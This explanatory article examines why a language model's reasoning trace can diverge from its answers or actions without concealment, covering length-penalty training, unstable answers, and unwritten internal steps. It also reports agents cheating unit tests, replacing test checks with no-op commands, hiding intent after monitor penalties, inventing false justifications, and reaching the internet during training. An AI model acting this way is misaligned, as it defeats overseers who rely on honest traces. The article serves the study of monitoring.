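# Innocent causes of mismatch between an AI model's reasoning and its actions

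## What an overseer compares, and what counts as a mismatch

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), is the text that a language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. Usually the answer follows from the trace. A mismatch occurs when it doesn't, or when the model does something the trace doesn't account for. The model may be hiding something from whoever reads the trace, but there are also several possible explanations in which it hides nothing. The difference matters because some AI developers now use a second model, an overseer, to read the traces of a model in training and flag inconsistencies. The overseer will wrongly flag many honest traces if it treats every mismatch as concealment, but it will miss real concealment if it excuses mismatches too readily.

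Traces became worth reading when developers began to train models to reason at length. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reward in such training normally depends on the final answer, and nobody grades the trace. The trace can therefore contain things that the model would never put in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. A Transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to write a token (a word or a piece of one). Longer chains of steps have to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory, so on hard tasks some of the reasoning must appear in the trace. On easy tasks, the model tends to write its reasoning down without needing to, and may skip it.

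Models produce reasoning traces faster than people can read them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early attempt to automate the reading. OpenAI used a simple prompt to have GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, monitor a reasoning model that was learning to pass unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should). GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it saw the trace as well as the actions than when it saw the actions alone. The reasoning model often stated its plan outright, in words such as "Let's hack".

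More text does not always help, though. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model missed 19 per cent of another's violations when it had the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also had the full trace. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records behind those figures or a reason why the model did worse with the full trace, so they are grounds for caution rather than a general rate.

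The developer can respond to a flag by blocking the action, substituting a safer one, or sending the case for closer review. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers in OpenAI's current system: probes look for patterns in the network's internal activity, reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use, other agents can go through the whole transcript, and human responders get an alert if the case may need their attention. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later.

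Developers can also use flags in training, by lowering the reward of a model that triggers one. OpenAI tried this in its 2025 study. The penalised agent cheated less than an unpenalised one, but the overseer missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the agent had learned to keep its intent out of the trace. OpenAI advised developers against penalising models strongly in this way.

Some of these uses can tolerate much more error than others. Korbak and colleagues point out that an overseer that raises many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again. A false alarm does more lasting harm when it feeds into a training penalty, because it penalizes the model for an honest but incomplete trace, and the model may not respond by writing a fuller one.

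### Three links

A mismatch can arise at any of three links between the network's inner workings and the thing the model finally does:

- Internal computation to trace. The network computes something, and the trace reports it well or badly.
- Trace to stated conclusion. The reasoning leads up to a sentence such as "so the answer is 42" or "I will fix the function", which may or may not follow from it.
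- Stated conclusion to action. The model gives its answer or edits a file, and this may or may not be what it had announced.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain, from model to trace to output to monitor, and extends it to actions for agents. An overseer with the raw trace and a log of actions can compare the reasoning with the conclusion and the conclusion with the action, but it can't compare the trace with the model's computation, which it doesn't see.

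The overseer often sees less than that. Li and colleagues rank the material an observer may have by how far it is from the model's computation: the network's activations (the numbers passing through it), the raw trace, a processed trace such as the summaries some providers release, and an explanation meant for users. Each step away can lose information. A summary may drop hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, so an overseer that reads only the summary may find a jump in the reasoning that the model never made.

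An overseer who has all the material can still misjudge a link. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some program code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, that model's final answer and the reference answer. The jury then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 cases, it matched the human label 42 per cent of the time, whereas answering "correct" every time would have scored 53 per cent. The jury unanimously accepted one analysis which claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program overflow its memory. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, but the jury seems to have accepted it because the explanation was coherent.

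### Faithful, incomplete, readable

A trace is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, take this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg. But nobody can observe the computation directly, so researchers have to measure faithfulness through the model's behaviour, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges.

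One way to do so is to ask where information flows. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) writes P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning the prompt affects the answer by way of the trace, P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut, P → A, which bypasses it. The trace is complete when it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, or in symbols

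I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

which means that to someone who already knows the trace, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer.

That test is useful, but it measures something other than accuracy. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a question so easy that the model has the answer before it writes a word. The trace and the answer are then two reports of the same earlier computation, so the trace may still be accurate even though the answer does not depend on it. Conversely, an answer may depend entirely on the trace, but through a code hidden in its wording, while the argument a reader sees is misleading.

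A trace is incomplete if what it says is true but it leaves out part of what mattered. A model asked for the floor area of a room 12 metres by 9, with an alcove of 2 by 3, may write "108 plus 6 is 114", which is correct but omits both multiplications. Zaman and Srivastava argue that some incompleteness is unavoidable, because a network spreads its computation over many parts at once and a trace has to compress it into a single sequence of words. People's explanations of their own decisions also leave plenty out. Much of the evidence for unfaithful traces comes from hint tests, in which an experimenter puts a suggested answer in the prompt, for example as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and checks whether a model swayed by the hint mentions it. A trace that omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, and Zaman and Srivastava object that the standard test conflates the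 two.

A model can also invent reasons in its reasoning trace, which is worse than leaving the real ones out. In an Anthropic experiment that Exame describes, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of recording that they had used the hints.

A faithful trace may also be unreadable. Suppose a user asks a question in English and the model reasons in Chinese, writing only steps that the network really used. The trace is faithful but useless to a user who knows no Chinese. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and on coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). A trace in the wrong language can get 0 for legibility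 and 4 for coverage. Neither score counts mismatches, so a trace that contains the necessary reasoning gets full marks for coverage even if another passage in it contradicts the final answer.

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating. It depends on the reader as much as on the trace, so a better overseer can raise it without any change to the model. High monitorability does not show that traces are faithful. In a hint test by Li and colleagues, an overseer correctly judged whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

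A model conceals its reasoning when it leaves out or disguises part of it because of what a reader would do on seeing it. A mismatch that does not come from concealment is innocent. Two numbers describe how well an overseer distinguishes concealment from innocent mismatches. The false positive rate is the share of honest traces that the overseer flags, so an overseer that flags 30 of 1,000 honest traces has a rate of 3 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are real cases of concealment. If the same overseer also flags ten real cases, its precision is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent.

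### The edited test file

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. It writes that it will fix a function, but then edits a test file without mentioning the edit.

The overseer sees a plain break between the stated conclusion and the action, and it has some reason for suspicion, since agents do cheat in this way. One of the agents that OpenAI penalised for its traces wrote a rambling passage about a counter that went up when it should not, ended on a plan to fix the code "or test adapted to behavior", and then replaced the test's check with a command that does nothing. OpenAI presents this as a case of hidden intent. Yet the trace does half-mention the test, and much of what makes OpenAI's reading persuasive is its knowledge of how it had trained the agent. An overseer that has only a trace and an edit is worse placed. At least six explanations fit:

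- Training had rewarded the model for reasoning in fewer tokens (length pressure), and the remark about the test was among the things that dropped out.
- The model worked out inside the network that the test itself was wrong, and acted on that without putting it in the trace. This is an unwritten step.
- The stated plan was a mistake. Once it had the files open, the model found the fault in the test and changed course without saying so, which is a silent repair.
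- The trace does refer to the edit, in a shorthand that the overseer could not parse.
- The model meant to edit the function and sent the edit to the wrong file, a slip of the general kind that researchers have looked for in poker by comparing the decisions that models state with those they execute.
- The model changed the test because that was the easy way to a pass, and left the edit out because a reader would have objected.

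Only the last of these is concealment, and the case as described doesn't show why the sentence is missing. It would help to know whether the test really was wrong, but that wouldn't be enough to explain the omission, because a model can hide a defensible edit or ruin a sound test by accident. A model can also cheat without any mismatch, by writing that it will disable the tests and then disabling them.

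### What makes a cause innocent

In all five innocent explanations, the gap would remain if nobody were going to read the trace, or if the reader had no objection to the edit. Length pressure, for example, removes the same remark regardless of who reads the trace. A cause is therefore innocent unless it depends on both who is reading and what that reader would do. The second condition is needed because writers also adapt to readers for harmless reasons. A model that skips elementary steps for an expert has taken account of its reader without concealing anything.

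A model sometimes writes a different reasoning trace when told that someone is reading it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when OpenAI told its model GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI was monitoring the trace, the model in some cases wrote substantially fewer reasoning tokens. This is evidence against an innocent explanation in those cases, but not proof, because the shorter traces may not have left out anything a reader would have objected to. OpenAI also said that its findings do not mean the model routinely deceives users.

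The criterion is hardest to apply when training has rewarded a model for omissions it didn't intend. If an overseer lowered an agent's reward, over thousands of attempts, whenever it mentioned changing a test in its trace, the agent might come to omit such remarks everywhere, watched or not, with no thought of a reader. In any single run the omission looks innocent, because the agent would have left out the same thing for any reader, but it has the habit only because the overseer penalized those remarks during training.

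Developers have come close to this by accident. OpenAI has a policy against grading traces during reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had graded them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the added worry about deploying those models. A technical error at Anthropic also exposed about 8 per cent of traces to the reward function, affecting Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating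 inadequate processes*.

Exposure of this sort may not teach a model to leave anything out. If it does, the model's lack of intent should not reassure the overseer much. Researchers disagree about whether incomplete traces are dangerous in themselves, but a penalty on incriminating sentences removes those sentences in particular, while ordinary shortening removes them only by chance. If the agent that edited the test file had been trained with such a penalty, it could have left the edit out of its trace without trying to hide anything, because an overseer had once punished it for mentioning such edits.

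## Reasoning shortened by training

Developers train models to reason briefly because every token takes time, computation and memory, and reasoning models write many that they don't need. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model. It wrote an average of 5,560 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Ordinary models could have solved many of those problems in fewer than 1,000 tokens. In the traces printed in the paper, the model checks the same steps several times.

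Training a model to reason briefly works better than stopping it at a limit and making it answer, because the model learns to spend a small budget on the steps that matter. A model that is stopped at a limit may not have got far. In one example, a model with a budget of 2,000 tokens spent 453 of them on understanding the problem and ran out before it found its mistake. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties as a primary strategy for such training. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 400 training steps with such penalties for a model from Naver, a South Korean internet company.

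### Three ways to reward brevity

The three methods below all use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same problem, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. In the formulas, n is the length of a response in tokens, and [correct] is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong.

ThinkPrune sets a hard limit, L, and discards everything after it before grading:

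reward = [correct, judged on the first L tokens only]

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a model that would have reached the right answer at token 4,100 gets no reward. Correct responses of 3,900 and 500 tokens both get a reward of 1, so a model that already stays within the limit gets no extra reward for writing less. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the limit in rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. The small model's average length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while its accuracy hardly changed, going from 56.8 to 57.4 per cent. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote about half as much after the same training, and its accuracy fell by three points.

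Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length, t, in the prompt, in words such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and take something off the reward for missing it:

reward = [correct] − α × |t − n|

They set α to 0.0003 and drew targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 1,400 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.0003 × 400 = 0.88. A correct response of 600 tokens gets the same reward, so the model learns not to fall short of the target as well as not to exceed it. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum and gives correct responses more reward the further they stay below it. Naver used both versions.

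The group length penalty comes from Kimi k1.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has no fixed limit or target, and instead compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give it in this form:

λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

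reward = 1 + β × λ for a correct response

reward = β × min(0, λ) for an incorrect one

Here n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group, and β sets how much length counts. Take a group whose shortest response has 400 tokens and whose longest has 1,000, and suppose that both are correct. Their length terms are:

- 400 tokens: 0.5 − 0/600 = +0.5
- 1,000 tokens: 0.5 − 600/600 = −0.5

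A correct response of 700 tokens, halfway between 400 and 1,000, gets 0. A wrong response of 400 tokens also gets 0, because wrong responses get no bonus for being short. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens still gets −0.5.

This penalty favors shorter responses however short they already are. If training brings the whole group down to between 40 and 100 tokens, the shortest correct response still gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5. *ERR+* (2026) explains an advantage of comparing lengths within a group, for a similar reward: hard problems need longer responses, so a fixed length penalty would fall most heavily on them. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that Kimi's penalty also pushes wrong responses to be shorter, so a model may collect reward for brevity instead of solving the problem. The rule for wrong responses limits this but doesn't remove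 it, since a wrong response still loses reward if it is longer than the midpoint.

None of these rewards depends on what the trace contains, so the gaps that they leave are innocent.

### Which sentences go first

Hou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases per 1,000 tokens of the small model's responses, before and after training. Phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, those that signal checking became slightly rarer, and those used in the calculation itself became slightly more common. They also had GPT-4o sort the steps of each response into phases of problem-solving. After training, the model spent a smaller share of its steps on reassessing the solution, exploring alternatives and presenting the final answer, and a larger share on applying theorems and computing. The shortened responses were about as predictable to another language model as the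 earlier ones, so shortening alone doesn't seem to produce strange vocabulary.

Aggarwal and Welleck found a similar pattern when they asked one model for responses of different lengths. Words of self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token responses, and words that draw a conclusion were between two and ten times as frequent. Most words of exploration were relatively more common in the short responses.

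In mathematics, these losses usually do little harm to a reader, because the calculation is still there. An agent's trace may suffer more. Before any length training, the coding agent that edits a test file might write this:

> The test expects an error for an empty list, but the function returns 0. I could make the function raise an error. Wait, the project's documentation gives 0 as the right result for an empty list. So the function is right and the test is wrong. Let me check that no other code expects an error. None does. I'll correct the test.

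After length training it might write:

> The test expects an error for an empty list. The function returns 0. I'll correct the test.

The second trace includes the facts and the decision but omits the reason for the decision. An agent that altered a sound test to get an easy pass could have written the same three sentences. The missing sentences begin with "Wait", "So" and "Let me check", the kinds of phrase that became rarer in the two experiments. But those experiments used mathematics problems, where a check mostly repeats work already written down, whereas in this example the correction contained the only evidence that the test was wrong.

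The harm also depends on what the overseer already knows. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not completely faithful, but an overseer that knows the fact can still follow it. If the trace leaves out something the model read in a project's documentation, the overseer can't work it out and would have to find the passage in the agent's log, which it may not have.

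### What shorter traces did to faithfulness

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether length pressure makes traces less faithful in practice. They trained each of three open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) separately with ThinkPrune, L1 and the group length penalty, on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They ran the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings for each model and fifteen in all.

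To measure faithfulness they used normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had introduced for the explanations that models give of their answers. The idea is that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, for example whether a patient with a certain age, weight and glucose level has diabetes.
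2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer. It then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient, who differs in one or two features.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the first model's reasoning trace in front of it.
4. The first model answers the question about the similar patient, and the experimenters count how often each kind of guess was right.

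If a_without and a_with are the predictor's accuracy without and with the trace, then

NSG = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

NSG is the improvement that the trace brings, divided by the largest improvement possible. For Olmo3-7B before any length training, predictors were right 64.2 per cent of the time without the trace and 77.9 per cent with it. The gain is 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, so NSG is about 38 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the trace made every prediction right, and a negative score would mean that it made predictions less accurate. Mayne and colleagues found scores between 11 and 37 per cent in 18 models, so even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

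The questions came from seven datasets. Six ask for a prediction about a person, such as whether an employee will resign or a cancer will return, and the seventh asks which group of people a self-driving car should spare. The table gives the results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, with NSG first and the model's consistency in brackets, both in per cent. Consistency is how often the model gives its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

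| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length training | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| Group length penalty | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

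Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The largest losses were in Olmo3-7B under L1, where traces became about 70 per cent shorter and NSG fell by nearly half. But the group length penalty made Qwen3-8B's traces 65 per cent shorter and slightly more faithful. ThinkPrune shortened the traces of Qwen3-8B by 42 per cent and those of Olmo3-7B by 29 per cent without reducing faithfulness. Evidently, a reader can sometimes learn as much about a model's decisions from a much shorter trace.

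### Unstable answers

Most of the loss seems to come from the model's answers becoming less consistent. If a model answers yes to a question in 60 per cent of attempts and no in the rest, nobody can predict its answer more than 60 per cent of the time, however good its trace is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this ceiling by calculating how well an ideal predictor would do by always guessing the model's most common answer. Before length training, the ceiling on NSG was between 64 and 73 per cent. It fell in most settings afterwards, and in the worst case, Olmo3-7B with a target of 3,000 tokens, it dropped by 26 points to 47 per cent.

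Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). In the L1 results, for example, Qwen3-8B was more faithful and gave more consistent answers with a target of 512 tokens than with a target of 3,000.

These results warrant some caution. The 15 settings are not independent evidence, because they come from only nine trained models, with each L1 model appearing three times. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate that the lower ceiling accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the eleven settings that got worse, and the other three are all versions of Qwen3-4B. L1 training may also have damaged Olmo3-7B as well as shortening its reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92 per cent to about 70, and it wrote about 1,400 tokens when the prompt asked for 3,000. But Qwen3-8B lost about as much accuracy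 with a target of 512 tokens, and its traces stayed as faithful as before.

The diabetes questions are an example of instability. Before length training, Olmo3-7B based its answers on glucose. It answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99 per cent of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91 per cent of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. NSG on these questions fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. The model no longer followed its rule reliably, but its traces disclosed the rule no less than before and still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

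Some mismatches that look like the result of terse reasoning are therefore caused by unstable answers. When a model trained for brevity states a rule and then departs from it, the reason may be that its answer varies between attempts, not that the trace left out an exception. A longer trace wouldn't help in that case, but running the same question several times would reveal the variation. This matters most for an overseer that follows a model across many cases, because NSG compares a trace with the model's answers to other questions, not with the answer in the same run.

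But not every inconsistency should be put down to chance. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Each model answered each question only once, so this could be an accident, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. A preference about whom to save would explain both answers better than the principle does, and an overseer that dismissed the case as instability would miss it.

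Instability is also a poor explanation for traces that were unfaithful to begin with. For two ordinary models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, Mayne and colleagues measured NSG of about 35 per cent against ceilings of 78 and 91 per cent, so chance doesn't account for most of what the models' explanations failed to convey. Concealment doesn't seem to account for most of it either. Mayne and colleagues found that badly misleading explanations of income predictions were associated with education and occupation, but not with race, sex or age. A model hiding its biases would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

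Length training made the text itself less useful for prediction, mainly on pairs of questions where the model changed its answer from one to the other. Even before training, the traces made predictions on such pairs slightly worse. In one pair, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, which was low for the first and medium for the second. Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second. Its trace for the first patient set genetic risk aside and relied on glucose, so all three predictors wrongly expected no for the second patient too. After length training, prediction scores on pairs like this fell by a further three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings.

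### When compression hides the reason

Sometimes an overseer only needs to notice that something improper has influenced an answer, and short traces held up better for this than for predicting what a model will do next. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this monitorability with hint tests, in which another model saw only the trace and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. Some hints revealed what the user wanted to hear. Others, in medical exam questions, presented a wrong answer as the view of colleagues or as what doctors usually diagnose.

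The score they used, called g-mean², combines the monitor's success at catching influenced answers with its success at leaving the others alone:

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches. It has to be estimated, because the model would sometimes have given the wrong answer without the cue. Suppose the model gives that answer in 20 per cent of attempts without the cue and 50 per cent with it. Of every 50 wrong answers given with the cue, the cue then accounts for at least 30, or 60 per cent. If the monitor flags 45 per cent of all the wrong answers given with the cue, TPR is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. TNR₀ is the share of responses that the monitor correctly doesn't flag when there is no cue, and TNR₁ is the same share when there is a cue but the model doesn't give the answer it suggests. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.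 A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.

No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on the cues about the user's wishes, even with traces up to 70 per cent shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user and said how the user's views affected the answer, which takes only a sentence.

On the medical cues, most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with L1's 512-token target, the heaviest compression, lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended on how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's, not on their absolute length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 to Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

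The traces failed in two ways. Some no longer mentioned the cue. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40 per cent of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6 per cent before training. In one question, a boy developed rigid muscles and a high fever after surgery, and the cue named the wrong drug as the usual choice. Before training, the model cited the cue as its reason for choosing that drug, but after training it chose the same drug and gave clinical reasons for it. Other traces still mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached by itself. For Qwen3-4B, the share of such traces rose from 11 to 37 per cent.

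A trace that omits the real reason for an answer and argues for it on other grounds looks like concealment to an overseer. Here the omission was innocent, but the overseer still didn't get the real reason, which it needed.

Other work has had mixed results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing traces above a fixed length. In *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), MacDermott, Wei and colleagues found no consistent effect from penalizing word count, although their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

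Small drops in monitorability may be noise. Guan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test in which monitorability seemed to decline late in a training run. By then the cues hardly affected the model's answers, so the score depended mostly on random variation. When OpenAI removed the unreliable cases, too few were left to report. A loss of 0.05 on the medical cues could easily be noise of this kind, but a loss of more than 0.2 in all three models is much harder to explain that way.

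Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not extend their tests to agents. They considered the SHADE-Arena benchmark, which gives agents a hidden task alongside a long and complicated ordinary one, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough to evaluate. It is still unknown how much of an agent's justification for an action such as editing a test file would remain after training for brevity.

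## Steps done without being written

A trace can lack a step because length training taught the model to leave it out, or because the model never needed to write it. In the second case, the network works the step out internally while producing the next token, so the answer is correct even though the trace omits the step. Nobody would find it suspicious if a trace left out one simple multiplication, but models can now leave out much larger steps.

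### How several steps fit into one token

A Transformer produces each token in a forward pass. The text so far enters the network as lists of numbers, which go up through a stack of layers, and the output of the top layer determines the next token. Each layer works on the results of the layers below it, so one layer can produce an intermediate result and a higher layer can use it before the model writes the next token.

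Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable ideas such as "Texas". When they gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". Inside the network, they found these steps:

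- The features for Dallas activated the features for Texas.
- The features for "capital" activated others that make the name of a capital city more likely as the next word.
- These and the Texas features together made "Austin" the most likely word.

Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer. To check that the answer depended on the Texas features, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and switched on the California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

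Unwritten steps can involve judgement as well as facts. In another test, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked for one other symptom a doctor should check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active in the network, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a disease of the bile ducts instead. The model had used a diagnosis to choose its answer before writing the diagnosis down. It gave the diagnosis in the next sentence as its reason, but an overseer who saw only the answer would not have seen it.

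These examples show that unwritten steps occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the cases where their method worked. It gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the network was doing.

### A mental sum and the model's account of it

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing any working. It follows two paths at the same time:

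- A rough path: something near 36 plus something near 60 is something near 92.
- A path for the last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 is a number ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. The model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, but it doesn't carry digits.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same two paths, so the model had not switched to the school method.

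The difference can be explained without intent. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. Nothing in training forced the two skills to agree. The model also had no reason to hide its real method, because readers would not have objected to it. Its explanation is still unfaithful rather than incomplete, because it describes a computation that did not take place.

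The model gave this account after its answer. If it had written out the column addition first, it might have used the written digits to reach the answer, and the account would have been true. An overseer that saw only the text would find no mismatch in either case, because the school method also gives 95. Detecting the discrepancy requires comparing the text with the activity inside the network.

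Sometimes a step described in the trace did not happen. Anthropic researchers gave a model a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. The model sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. Their method misses most of the network's computation, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the model made up the cosine. But an overseer should not assume that every number given without working was calculated. The overseer can check the number, and a wrong value suggests a guess. If the prompt contains a hint, though, the overseer can learn little about how the model reached an answer that agrees with it.

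### Computing a step and recalling an answer

A trace may also lack a step because the model remembered the answer instead of working it out. It could have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in training that it links them directly, without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut of this kind and the two-step route both contributed to the answer.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, designed a test to separate working out an answer from recalling it. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can work out that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year, but "United States" is also a good guess for almost any question about an American actress. The researchers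 therefore kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' training data. They also removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording. They found that 85 per cent of an earlier set of test questions were open to shortcuts.

They then counted how often each model that knew both facts separately combined them without writing the middle fact. The best models did this about 80 per cent of the time when the middle fact was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. When the models could write their reasoning, they did much better, and the kind of fact mattered much less. These models are now two years old, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between countries and years is still a reason not to assume that a model that can do one kind of step silently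 can do another that looks equally easy.

Recall matters to an overseer because there is no obvious limit on how hard a problem a model can answer from memory. A model that has memorized a solution can give it at once, however many steps the solution originally took. A coding agent, for example, might fix a bug without diagnosing it because it remembers the published fix. An overseer can test for recall by changing the names or numbers in the problem, since a model that is only recalling will tend to give the old answer or fail.

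A reader might also object to the recall itself, for example if a model takes an exam and remembers leaked answers. A trace that gives the answer without its source may still be innocent, because the model might have left the source out no matter who was reading. But if the model writes a fake derivation because an examiner would reject a remembered answer, it is concealing its reasoning.

### Where silent reasoning fails

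Models often know two facts and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports earlier findings that a network may find the middle fact correctly, but its higher layers often don't use it. An early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), used prompts about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Larger models were better at identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder, but no better at using that to find his mother.

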